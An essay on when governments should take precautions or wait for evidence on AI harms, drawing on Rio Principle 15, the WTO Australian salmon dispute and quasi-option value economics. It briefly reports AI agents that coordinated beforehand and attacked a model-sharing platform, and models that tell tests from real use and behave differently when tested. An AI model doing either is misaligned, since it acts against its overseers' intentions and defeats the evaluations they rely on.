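# When to wait and when to take precautions: consistent reasoning across AI harms

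## What are precaution and wait-and-see?

Precaution and wait-and-see are two policies towards an activity that may cause harm. Under precaution, a government restricts the activity, or prepares for its effects, before anyone has shown that it causes harm. Under wait-and-see, the government allows the activity, watches the effects and changes policy if harm appears. Governments have faced this choice over asbestos, coastal building and the logging of old forests. They now face it over artificial intelligence (AI), where the possible harms include lost jobs, new weapons and systems that people can no longer control.

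Many people who advise on AI recommend waiting on some harms and taking precautions against others. The same adviser may tell a government to wait for data before acting on employment, but not before acting on loss of control. Critics call this a double standard. Some want early action on jobs as well. The policy organisation Fathom argues in *AI and Work* that uncertainty is no reason to hold off, because the institutions that could respond to a labour-market shock take years to build. Others want governments to wait for evidence of catastrophic risks too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how politicians in California opposed an AI bill because it dealt with risks that nobody had yet observed. The paper rejects this as too high a bar, partly because existing evidence is skewed towards impacts that have precedents and are easy to measure.

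The adviser could reply that one rule can recommend different policies when the facts differ. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the rule is and how much the facts differ.

### Waiting to regulate and waiting to deploy

The word "wait" causes much confusion because it can refer to delaying either regulation or deployment. In July 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to put off shared rules for AI, telling them "do not wait", as UN News reported in *'The science is here'* (2026). He would presumably not object to a company holding back a finished model for six more months of tests. Wait-and-see means only delaying regulation, which lets the technology go ahead. Delaying deployment holds the technology back, so it is a precaution, whether a company chooses the delay or a law requires it.

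The difference matters for one of the better arguments about jobs. In a study summarised by the journal *Economic Policy* in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that nobody can easily assess whether AI will replace workers without deploying it in real markets. He therefore sees little sense in slowing research and deployment, so long as people can later "un-deploy" the technology or fix what it has done. This is an argument against waiting to deploy, but it does not settle what a government should do in the meantime. A government could let every product go to market and still start immediately on better employment statistics or retraining schemes. That would be a milder form of precaution, because the government would be preparing for job losses without restricting AI.

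Wait-and-see also requires someone to watch for the harm and be able to change policy when it appears. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that policy discussions emerged only after AI was in wide use. If nobody was collecting information on AI's effects before those discussions began, the states were not following wait-and-see in any useful sense.

### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

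The most often quoted formulation of precaution comes from environmental policy. It is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which a United Nations conference adopted in Rio de Janeiro. Under this principle, states are to apply a precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

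Nearly every phrase sets a condition. Australian courts have had to interpret these conditions because a national agreement of May 1992 contains almost the same words. Stephen Estcourt, a judge of the Supreme Court of Tasmania, reviews their decisions in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings* (2014).

The precautionary principle applies only when there is a threat, and public anxiety does not amount to one. In 2006 the telecommunications company Telstra wanted to build a mobile phone base station in a Sydney suburb, but the local council refused permission because residents feared the radiation. The court overturned the refusal. According to a summary of the judgment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the principle did not apply because emissions met the public health standard and no evidence pointed to harm. The threat does not have to be likely, however. In a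 later case about logging in Victoria, the judge held that a remote risk can still be real, provided it is not far-fetched or fanciful.

The damage must be "serious or irreversible", so either condition is enough. Serious damage qualifies even if people could later repair it. Read literally, the phrase also includes modest but permanent damage, which is one reason philosophers still argue about what it covers.

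*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that decision theorists distinguish three ways of lacking certainty that people don't separate in ordinary speech. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have at best partial or imprecise probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't even know all the outcomes. Principle 15 mentions only a lack of "full" certainty. Scientists almost never have full certainty, so on its face this condition excludes very little. The judge in the logging case asked for substantial uncertainty instead.

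When these conditions hold, officials lose only one argument for delay, that the science is incomplete. They may still postpone a measure because it would not work or would cost too much for what it achieves, and the word "cost-effective" makes the second reason explicit. Under the Australian text, which omits that word, decision-makers are to weigh the consequences of the various options by their risk, and the courts have added that any response must be proportionate. The reference to capabilities allows poorer states to do less. Principle 15 is about the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy.

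Estcourt sets out the steps a court follows when applying the Australian version. The court first asks whether there is a real threat of serious or irreversible damage and whether the uncertainty about it is material. If both are true, the burden of proof passes to whoever proposes the activity, who must show that the threat is negligible. The court then considers whether careful management could deal with the threat and whether the proposed precaution is proportionate to it.

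In one case, an applicant wanted to subdivide coastal land at Waratah Bay. The tribunal said it would refuse the permit unless the applicant produced an assessment of the coastal hazards. The applicant produced one, and the tribunal refused the permit because the evidence showed that the sea would cover the site by 2100 without protective work. In other cases, courts have been open to adaptive management, in which a project starts small and expands as uncertainty shrinks. This combines elements of precaution and wait-and-see, since the activity goes ahead and people learn from it, but only as far as the evidence so far allows.

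### Weak and strong forms

Principle 15 is the usual example of a weak precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The usual example of a strong one is the *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on in 1998 and the Science and Environmental Health Network published. Unlike Principle 15, it applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It also says that precautionary measures "should be taken", whereas Principle 15 only rules out uncertainty as a reason to postpone them. And it places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity from the start. Applied to AI, a strong principle would require a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

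The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports a common complaint that the principle is vacuous in its weak form and irrational in its strong one. The essay *Precautions & nature* develops the second charge by arguing that regulation creates risks of its own, so a principle that forbids any risky step also forbids the regulation it requires and gives no guidance. For example, radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Banning such tools until someone had proved them safe would leave some cancers undetected for longer, which is also a threat to human health. The objection is hard to answer if every threat counts. It is much weaker against a rule with a threshold of seriousness, because most side effects of regulation fall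 below the threshold, but it returns whenever acting and not acting both carry a grave risk.

Weak precaution seems to me less empty than its critics claim, at least when applied to the dispute over AI.

Weak precaution rules out the California politicians' argument, provided the risks are real and serious, because "nobody has observed this yet" is just an appeal to uncertainty. For the same reason, it rules out "wait for the data" as a complete answer on jobs if the disruption could be serious. An adviser who accepts weak precaution and still recommends waiting on jobs needs another reason, such as that a mistake would be easy to correct. Weak precaution leaves open how much to do and at what cost.

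### Three AI harms and three features

Three categories of AI harm dominate the dispute. One is labour disruption, which means job loss, reduced hiring or lower wages caused by AI. For example, a junior writer might be unable to find a first job because clients now use a chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. It found no effect on overall employment in evidence published before December 2025, but it did find signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, including writing.

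Catastrophic misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm on a very large scale. For instance, a novice might make a biological weapon with the help of a model's laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices such help. Bengio and colleagues add that it is still hard to tell how much material obstacles hinder such attempts.

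In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists it as a catastrophic harm, along with cyberattacks and bioweapon misuse. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. The attack is the nearest concrete example of a loss of control. The agents acted against human intentions, but people found out and investigated, so the attack meets only half of the definition and is better seen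 as an early sign than as the full harm.

These harms differ in severity, which any sensible rule takes into account. Three other features determine whether a society can learn from a mistake and repair it.

A step or a harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or only at prohibitive cost. A step can be irreversible before it causes any harm. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, nobody can recall them, even if years pass before anyone misuses the model. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information that arrives later if one delays an irreversible step.

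Observability is how reliably people can detect a harm, or an early sign of it, and trace it to its cause. Even job losses, which may seem easier to observe than loss of control, can be hard to observe. RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* finds "limited visibility" into AI's effects on the labour market even with the best analysis. This is a problem for any plan to wait for labour-market data before acting.

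Feedback time is how long it takes, once a harm starts, to detect it and respond effectively. Detecting the harm from asbestos took so long that, by the time science had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Fathom's point about slow institutions concerns the response. Statistics could reveal a fall in hiring within months, but workers might still wait years for help.

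### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt, and possibly entrench, measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Irreversibility can therefore count against precaution too, since some laws are hard to repeal.

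In July 2026, the United Nations panel restated the dilemma with an emphasis on delay, saying that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decisions that depend on it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so the agreement between the two texts carries less weight than agreement between unconnected groups would. Bengio has also taken a side, telling the UN Security Council in a September 2026 speech on uncontrolled AI agents that AI agents had acted in "unacceptably dangerous ways".

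A government cannot resolve the dilemma for AI as a whole, because which error it should prefer depends on the harm. For severe harms, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence, while accepting that early measures are more likely to backfire.

A government can also ease the dilemma by accepting more kinds of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, alongside observed harms. Such evidence can be available before harm occurs, but it is less dependable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real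 deployment, so a regulator who relies on such tests may see behaviour that a model shows only when tested.

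## When is treating two harms differently inconsistent?

Treating two harms differently is inconsistent only if it means judging them by different standards. A standard is a rule for deciding, such as "act now if waiting would do more harm than acting", and a policy is what the rule recommends given the facts. An adviser who waits on job losses and takes precautions against loss of control has two policies, but may be applying the same standard to both.

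The same standard, minimising expected loss, can lead to different policies for two harms. Suppose each harm has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and would do 100 units of damage. Early action against either would prevent it entirely but impose a loss of 5 units. If society could later repair 80 units of the first harm without further loss, waiting has an expected loss of 10 per cent of the remaining 20 units, which is 2 units, so waiting is better than acting. If society could repair only 10 units of the second harm, waiting has an expected loss of 9 units, so acting is better.

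The conclusion depends on how much harm society can repair. If it could repair only 40 units of the first harm, waiting would result in a loss of 6 units, and a government following the rule would act on both harms. Treating the harms alike can also be inconsistent. With the original figures, a government that waited on both would follow the rule for one and break it for the other.

### Legal tests of consistency

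The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines for precautionary measures in the European Union, partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Measures must be proportionate, which means that they fit the level of protection society has chosen and don't aim at zero risk. They must also be non-discriminatory, which means that they treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there are objective grounds for an exception. This requirement applies equally to a critic who demands one policy for every AI harm and an adviser who favours two.

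Measures must also be consistent with earlier ones. When scientists lack the data to characterise a risk, the measures should resemble those already in force in equivalent areas where all the data are available. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify treating a hazard more harshly than a well-understood equivalent. An equivalent can be hard to find. Someone worried about AI-assisted biological weapons could point to existing controls on dangerous pathogens, but loss of control over AI has no obvious counterpart.

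World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let one country challenge another for treating comparable risks inconsistently. The test is in Article 5.5 of the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers measures to protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. Each country may choose its own level of protection, but it must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels it applies in different situations. To win a case, a complainant must show that a country protects itself more against one risk than against a comparable one, that the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that it results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The trade requirement doesn't carry over to the AI dispute, where a double standard would be a fault even if it didn't affect trade.

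WTO law separates standards from policies. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, calls the level of protection an objective and the measure an instrument for reaching it. The same high level of protection may require only a lenient measure against a small risk but a strict one against a large risk.

### The Australian salmon dispute

Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon, saying it wanted to keep out 24 fish diseases. Canada challenged the ban. The WTO panel that heard the case focused on adult, wild Pacific salmon caught in the ocean, and compared it with other fish that Australia allowed in. Two of its four comparisons were with uncooked fish for people to eat, such as herring, cod, haddock and eel. The third was with whole frozen herring for bait, and the fourth was with live ornamental fish.

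Australia argued that two products were comparable only if both the disease and its consequences were the same. The panel held that one shared disease of concern was enough, because otherwise a country could escape the test by listing so many diseases that no other product carried them all. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel.

Australia also said that it had not finished assessing the other fish. It had begun a risk analysis for ornamental fish in 1997 and planned to start one for bait in April 1998. The panel replied that a country's current rules, or its lack of specific rules, reflect a level of protection whether or not it has assessed the risk. By the same reasoning, a government that leaves an AI harm unregulated while it waits for evidence has accepted some level of risk, and it has to be able to defend that level alongside those it applies to other harms.

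The ban might still have passed the test if salmon had been more dangerous than the other fish, but the evidence suggested it was less dangerous. One of the panel's scientific advisers ranked live fish as the riskiest, bait second and ocean-caught salmon as the safest. Bait goes straight into the water, whereas processors gut salmon and most people cook it. Australia had imported almost 59 million live ornamental fish between 1988 and 1995, and another adviser linked the arrival of the fish disease furunculosis in Australia to imported goldfish. Australia accepted the ranking as a generalisation, but insisted that only full risk assessments could settle specific cases.

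Australia's remaining argument was that salmon might carry additional diseases, but scientists had detected only five of the 24 diseases in the kind of salmon under examination. One of the diseases that worried Australia most was known to occur in bait herring and ornamental fish, but nobody had reported it in that salmon. When the panel asked Australia to justify treating the products differently, Australia answered only that risk analyses were scheduled or under way. In June 1998 the panel found the distinction between salmon and the bait herring and ornamental fish arbitrary or unjustifiable.

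The panel also found a disguised restriction on trade. A draft government report in 1995 had recommended allowing the salmon in under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 kept the ban without explaining the change. The panel suggested that pressure to protect Australia's salmon industry might have been the reason. The Appellate Body rejected one of the factors the panel relied on because it repeated another, but it upheld the finding in October 1998.

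It also required a country to state its level of protection, not necessarily in numbers, but precisely enough for others to check its measures against that level. If the country doesn't, a panel may infer the level from the measures the country applies. Australia had said it wanted a very low risk but not zero, and a total ban goes further than that. The same requirement would be useful in the AI dispute. If an adviser on AI never states a standard, critics can reasonably infer one from the adviser's recommendations.

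*The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines* (Taylor, 2000) reports that Australia lifted the salmon ban in July 1999. Article 5.5 would also have allowed it to restrict bait and ornamental fish instead. A finding of inconsistency doesn't determine which of the two policies should change. An adviser with a double standard on AI could remove it either by taking precautions against job losses or by dropping precautions against loss of control.

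### Can a precautionary rule contradict itself?

Australia's treatment of salmon was inconsistent with its treatment of other fish. Some critics of precaution argue that a precautionary rule can be inconsistent even when applied to a single harm. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that strong precaution also forbids the regulation it requires, because regulation deprives people of benefits and may lead them to replace one danger with another, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal.

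The cost of a regulation can itself endanger lives. Sunstein discusses a proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. On the worst assumptions, keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But spending on regulation leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so $200 million would lead to almost 30. The most optimistic estimate is one death per $50 million, or four deaths. Sunstein endorses none of these estimates, but a rule against any plausible threat to life would forbid both the old limit and the new one.

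According to Sunstein, many people believe that strong precaution gives them an answer because they look at only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind and dangers from new technology, but overlook the side effects of regulation. People who rely on strong precaution can therefore easily adopt a double standard without noticing. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) asks whether slowing AI research would help to prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in the lives of millions. Someone who applies strong precaution only to the risk of extinction reaches an answer by ignoring the possible harm from delay. Sunstein does not object to weak precaution, and he later wrote about narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms.

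Daniel Steel replies that a precautionary rule must not recommend against the same measure it recommends. To apply this requirement, one first sets how severe a harm must be, and how much evidence of it is needed, to trigger the rule. The rule then cannot recommend a precaution that itself threatens a harm meeting both thresholds. If several precautions pass this test, Steel prefers the least costly.

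A rule might restrict any activity that could plausibly, on scientific grounds, cause a catastrophe. It could not justify replacing nuclear power with coal, because coal contributes to global warming, which may itself be catastrophic, but it could justify switching to a source that carried no risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, the 30 possible deaths from the cost of the arsenic limit would not count against a precaution unless 30 deaths are a catastrophe.

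Steel's requirement answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but it doesn't prevent every double standard. An adviser could require little evidence before taking precautions against loss of control and much more before taking them against job losses. Each rule might meet the requirement on its own, but the adviser would still have to explain why the thresholds differ.

### Peterson's incoherence argument

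The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that precaution conflicts with other principles of rational choice. The precautionary rule in one of Peterson's proofs is fairly modest. If two options could lead to equally terrible outcomes, and the chances are not negligible, one should prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to do so. Peterson proves that nobody can combine this rule with three other conditions:

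- A decision-maker can rank all the options in a consistent order.
- An option never ranks below another if it turns out at least as well in every possible circumstance.
- If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a terrible outcome exactly makes up for it.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) uses a simplified example to illustrate an exact balance between two options. The first gives a 25 per cent chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10, where only losing 10 is a catastrophe. The second gives chances of 15, 35, 35 and 15 per cent for the same outcomes, so the best outcome is less likely, but so is the worst. If these differences balance, a decision-maker should be indifferent between the two options. The precautionary rule nevertheless ranks the second higher, because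 it makes the catastrophe less likely.

Boyer-Kassem rejects the condition about exact compensation. People who believe in precaution often think no ordinary benefit can offset a catastrophe, so the condition assumes what they deny. Steel objects that an exact balance makes little sense when people can describe likelihoods only in rough terms such as "not very likely". Boyer-Kassem adds that Peterson's framework requires a list of the possible outcomes, but many people want precaution precisely when nobody can list them. The damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer is a standard example of an unforeseen outcome.

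Stewart has since shown that the conflict doesn't depend on being able to compare all outcomes or all likelihoods. One proof concerns a version of precaution that counts two options as both acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. This version conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, bad outcomes should be less likely. If two options carry the same risk of catastrophe and one has better prospects otherwise, surely one should choose the better option. Stewart concedes that a defender of precaution might drop the clause about ties, but proves a second result for a version without it, using a weaker condition about compensation than Peterson's.

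These proofs don't rule out precaution against AI catastrophes, but its defenders must choose between two positions. An adviser can weigh catastrophes against ordinary gains and losses, and recommend precaution when the possible loss is large enough. Or the adviser can hold that no ordinary gain makes up for a catastrophe, and reject the condition about compensation. Weighing gains and losses for jobs while refusing to weigh them for loss of control is consistent only if a stated threshold of severity separates the two.

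### How selective is precaution in practice?

Governments don't seem to follow a general policy of precaution. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), by James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, tested the common belief that Europe is more cautious than the United States. Earlier studies had looked at a few prominent cases, which might have been unusual. Hammitt and his colleagues instead compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they recorded whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly.

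Over the whole period, they found no significant difference between the two sides when averaged across the risks. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990. Trends varied by risk, and the most common pattern was no change in which side was stricter.

This is good evidence that precaution is selective, but weaker evidence that it is arbitrary. The study compared how strict policies were, and policies can differ because the facts differ. Europe and the United States might face different levels of exposure to a chemical, or different costs in replacing it. To show a double standard, someone would have to go through the risks one by one and ask why the policies differ, as the panel did with Australia's fish.

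### A test for the AI dispute

Someone who treats two harms differently should be able to name a difference between them, show that it matters to the decision, and show that it exists. Australia could do only the first two. It said that salmon posed a greater risk of disease, which would have been a good reason for stricter rules, but the evidence didn't support this claim.

Other arguments fail because they rely on a difference that is real but irrelevant. For example, governments have dealt with mass unemployment before but never with a loss of control over AI. Novelty by itself doesn't favour either waiting or acting. It becomes relevant if it means that institutions exist to repair one harm but not the other, but then the relevant difference is how well society can repair each harm. Whether people choose to run a risk is more likely to be relevant. Article 5.5 mentions the special character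 of health risks that people take voluntarily, and a similar distinction could justify treating a worker who loses a job to AI differently from a person who chooses to use a chatbot.

A critic who alleges inconsistency also has to support the charge. The Appellate Body compares only situations that have something in common, and Canada had to present evidence that the distinction was arbitrary before Australia had to answer it. AI harms have enough in common when a single decision, such as whether to release a model, affects them all. Neither side needs certainty, since the panel asked only which fish the available evidence suggested were riskier.

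In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and object that existing rules cover only narrower risks such as privacy and consumer safety. Extinction differs from a breach of privacy in magnitude and permanence, which both matter to the decision, so treating it differently passes the test if it is a real possibility. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists don't agree on the probability of extinction, but hold that this is no excuse for inaction. By the same reasoning, they cannot dismiss a less severe harm merely because its probability is disputed, although they may give it less weight.

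An adviser is most likely to justify waiting on job losses by saying they are reversible, because governments can compensate workers and workers can find new jobs. Reversibility clearly matters, since the choice between waiting and acting in the invented example depended on how much society could repair. But it is harder to show that job losses are reversible. If young people who miss their first job never catch up with those who found one, part of the damage is permanent, and the case for waiting is weaker than the adviser supposes.

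## When does irreversibility favour holding back?

A government that holds back from an irreversible step can still take it later, when it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that it can therefore be right to hold back even when the step's expected benefits exceed its expected costs. This is true even for someone who cares only about average results.

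### A two-period example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new activity. The activity brings a benefit of 3 in the first period. In the second period, it has a 0.6 probability of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 0.4 probability of doing damage of 12. Between the two periods, everyone learns which it will be. If the government holds back, it gets nothing in the first period but can still allow the activity in the second.

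Suppose first that nobody can stop the activity once it has begun. Allowing it now is worth 3 + (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12), which is 4.2. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would favour going ahead, because this is positive. But a government that holds back can allow the activity later, only if the news is good. That is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so holding back is better.

If the government can stop the activity later at no cost, it should allow the activity immediately. It gains 3 in the first period, then continues if the news is good and stops if the news is bad, for a total value of 3 + 6 = 9. Holding back is still worth only 6, because it gives up the 3 from the first period.

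Finally, suppose the refusal is permanent, perhaps because the only company able to carry out the project will leave. Refusing is then worth 0, while allowing the activity is worth 4.2 even if nobody can stop it, so allowing it is better.

| | Allow now | Hold back now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the activity is irreversible | 4.2 | 6 | Hold back |
| Neither is irreversible | 9 | 6 | Allow |
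| Both are irreversible | 4.2 | 0 | Allow |
| Only the refusal is irreversible | 9 | 0 | Allow |

The probabilities and possible damage are the same in every row. Holding back is the better choice only when the activity is harder to reverse than the refusal.

### What quasi-option value measures

In the first row, a government that held back but ignored the news would have to plan for the second period using the average result, (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) = 1.2. A government that uses the news can expect 6. The difference, 4.8, is the quasi-option value. It can never be negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the average anyway.

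A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify holding back. The government gains 4.8 from the information but gives up the first-period payment of 3, so its net gain is 1.8. If the activity paid 5 in the first period, the quasi-option value would still be 4.8, but allowing the activity would be the better choice, worth 6.2. Finance theorists call the net gain the "option value". *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the two values differ in general, contrary to Fisher's argument that they are equivalent. Someone who cites the value of learning as a reason to pause AI development therefore has to subtract what would be lost by pausing.

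The result also depends on the chance of learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. If the news in the example had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time, holding back would be worth 3.6, less than the 4.2 from going ahead. The chance has to be above 62.5 per cent for holding back to be the better choice. A proposal to wait should therefore state what people expect to learn and how likely they are to learn it. The example also assumes that the news arrives whether or not the activity goes ahead, which may be untrue of a technology whose effects appear only in use.

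Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD notes that a forest that farmers have cleared may grow back looking much like the original but with different ecological features. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that would fade on their own from effects that people could reverse if they tried. In the example, the government should allow the activity straight away if stopping it after bad news would cost less than 7.5. If stopping would cost more than that, the government should hold back, even though the activity is not strictly irreversible.

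The essay adds that waiting can reduce an action's benefits or let the opportunity to act pass. If waiting reduced the later gain from 10 to less than 7, allowing the activity immediately would be better, even if nobody could ever stop it.

Few people have estimated how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of AI, where people disagree widely about the size of the harms and benefits.

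### Epstein's general condition

Most choices are about how much to do rather than whether to do it. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition for when people making these choices should do less of something now because they expect better information later.

The condition is about how acting now affects what people can achieve later, assuming they then make the best choice. This effect depends on what they will believe by then. Better information spreads out their possible later beliefs without changing the average belief. If the effect is a concave function of beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downwards, this spread lowers the average effect. People should then do less now, whereas they should do more if the graph bends upwards.

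In the example, let *p* be the probability that people assign to the good outcome at the start of the second period. If the activity is already under way and nobody can stop it, the second period is worth 10*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 12. If the government held back, the second period is worth 22*p* − 12 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Having acted early therefore makes no difference to the second period's value when 22*p* − 12 is positive, and lowers it by 12 − 22*p* when 22*p* − 12 is negative. Plotted against *p*, this change in value is a graph that bends downwards.

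With no news, *p* stays at 0.6 and acting early makes no difference to the second period. With full news, *p* rises to 1 or falls to 0, and acting early has a 40 per cent chance of losing 12. The prospect of news therefore lowers the value of acting early by 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, which is the quasi-option value again.

If people can stop the activity later but can't reverse a refusal, the graph bends upwards, and expecting to learn more raises the value of going ahead early, also by 4.8. Expecting to learn more is therefore a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to revise, which is sometimes to go ahead.

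### Harms that accumulate

For many harms, early activity adds to later damage, an important feature that the example leaves out. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for roughly a century, and the risk of asbestosis seems to depend on how long someone breathed in the fibres. People can still respond to bad news by cutting back, but the more they have already done, the more they have to cut.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) test the precautionary principle by imagining two societies that consume a useful but possibly toxic substance over two periods. Both start with the same beliefs about the damage, which is proportional to the amount that has built up. Only one society expects scientists to learn more before the second period. As Gollier et al. interpret the principle, that society should consume less of the substance in the first period.

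Expecting to learn more has two opposite effects on how much a society should sacrifice now. A society that will know more can use the substance freely if it proves harmless and cut back if it proves toxic, so on average it will be better off later and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But reacting to the news also makes its future more variable, which gives it a reason to hold something back in case the news is bad.

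Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists describe these with a utility function, *v*, which measures how much well-being people get from a given level of consumption. Two features of the function matter here:

- Absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′. It measures how strongly people dislike a gamble.
- Absolute prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. It measures how strongly people respond to a riskier future by saving more now.

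Gollier and colleagues first suppose there is no irreversibility beyond the build-up itself. They show that better information reduces first-period consumption only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. The condition is also sufficient for a widely used family of utility functions, and for risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes. Outside these cases, better information can favour either more consumption or less.

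The condition becomes simpler if people have constant relative risk aversion, meaning they feel the same about gambling a given share of their wealth whether they are rich or poor. For consumption *c*, the utility function is then *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where the coefficient γ measures how averse to risk people are. Risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion if γ + 1 is greater than 2γ, which requires γ to be below 1. If γ equals 1, the function becomes logarithmic and the prospect of information makes no difference. If γ is above 1, the prospect of information favours consuming more of the substance now.

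Someone whose coefficient is exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth. Someone with a coefficient below 1 would take the bet, but it is not obvious that most people would. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of the coefficient from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets.

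In this model, the people who most dislike risk are the least keen to cut back while they wait for better science, which counts against the claim that uncertainty always favours precaution. But the result concerns only the extra precaution that people should take because they expect to learn more. If the damage they already expect outweighs the benefits, they should cut back however much or little they dislike risk.

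Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays. In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, going from no information to the most informative case reduced first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With a coefficient of 1, information made no difference until it was good enough that people would want to remove the substance and find they couldn't. Beyond that point, it reduced consumption. With a coefficient of 2, more information sometimes reduced consumption and sometimes increased it, because the two considerations conflicted.

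*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) objects that this makes the case for holding back look weaker than it is. It argues that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so irreversibility may still favour restraint when the condition fails. It considers the cases where irreversibility does not favour restraint special and probably unimportant in practice. The simulation with a coefficient of 2 partly supports this view, since more information reduced consumption over some of the range.

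But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, which also defends the effect, accepts that it fails when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time. With constant relative risk aversion, this means they have a high coefficient of risk aversion. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how common the exceptions are. Neither side's results support a general rule that more uncertainty calls for more precaution.

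### Precautions can be irreversible too

A power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Economists call such a cost "sunk". Kolstad (1996) examines the conflict this creates in climate policy in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. People who expect to learn more have a reason to emit less, in case the damage is permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution controls, in case the investment is wasted.

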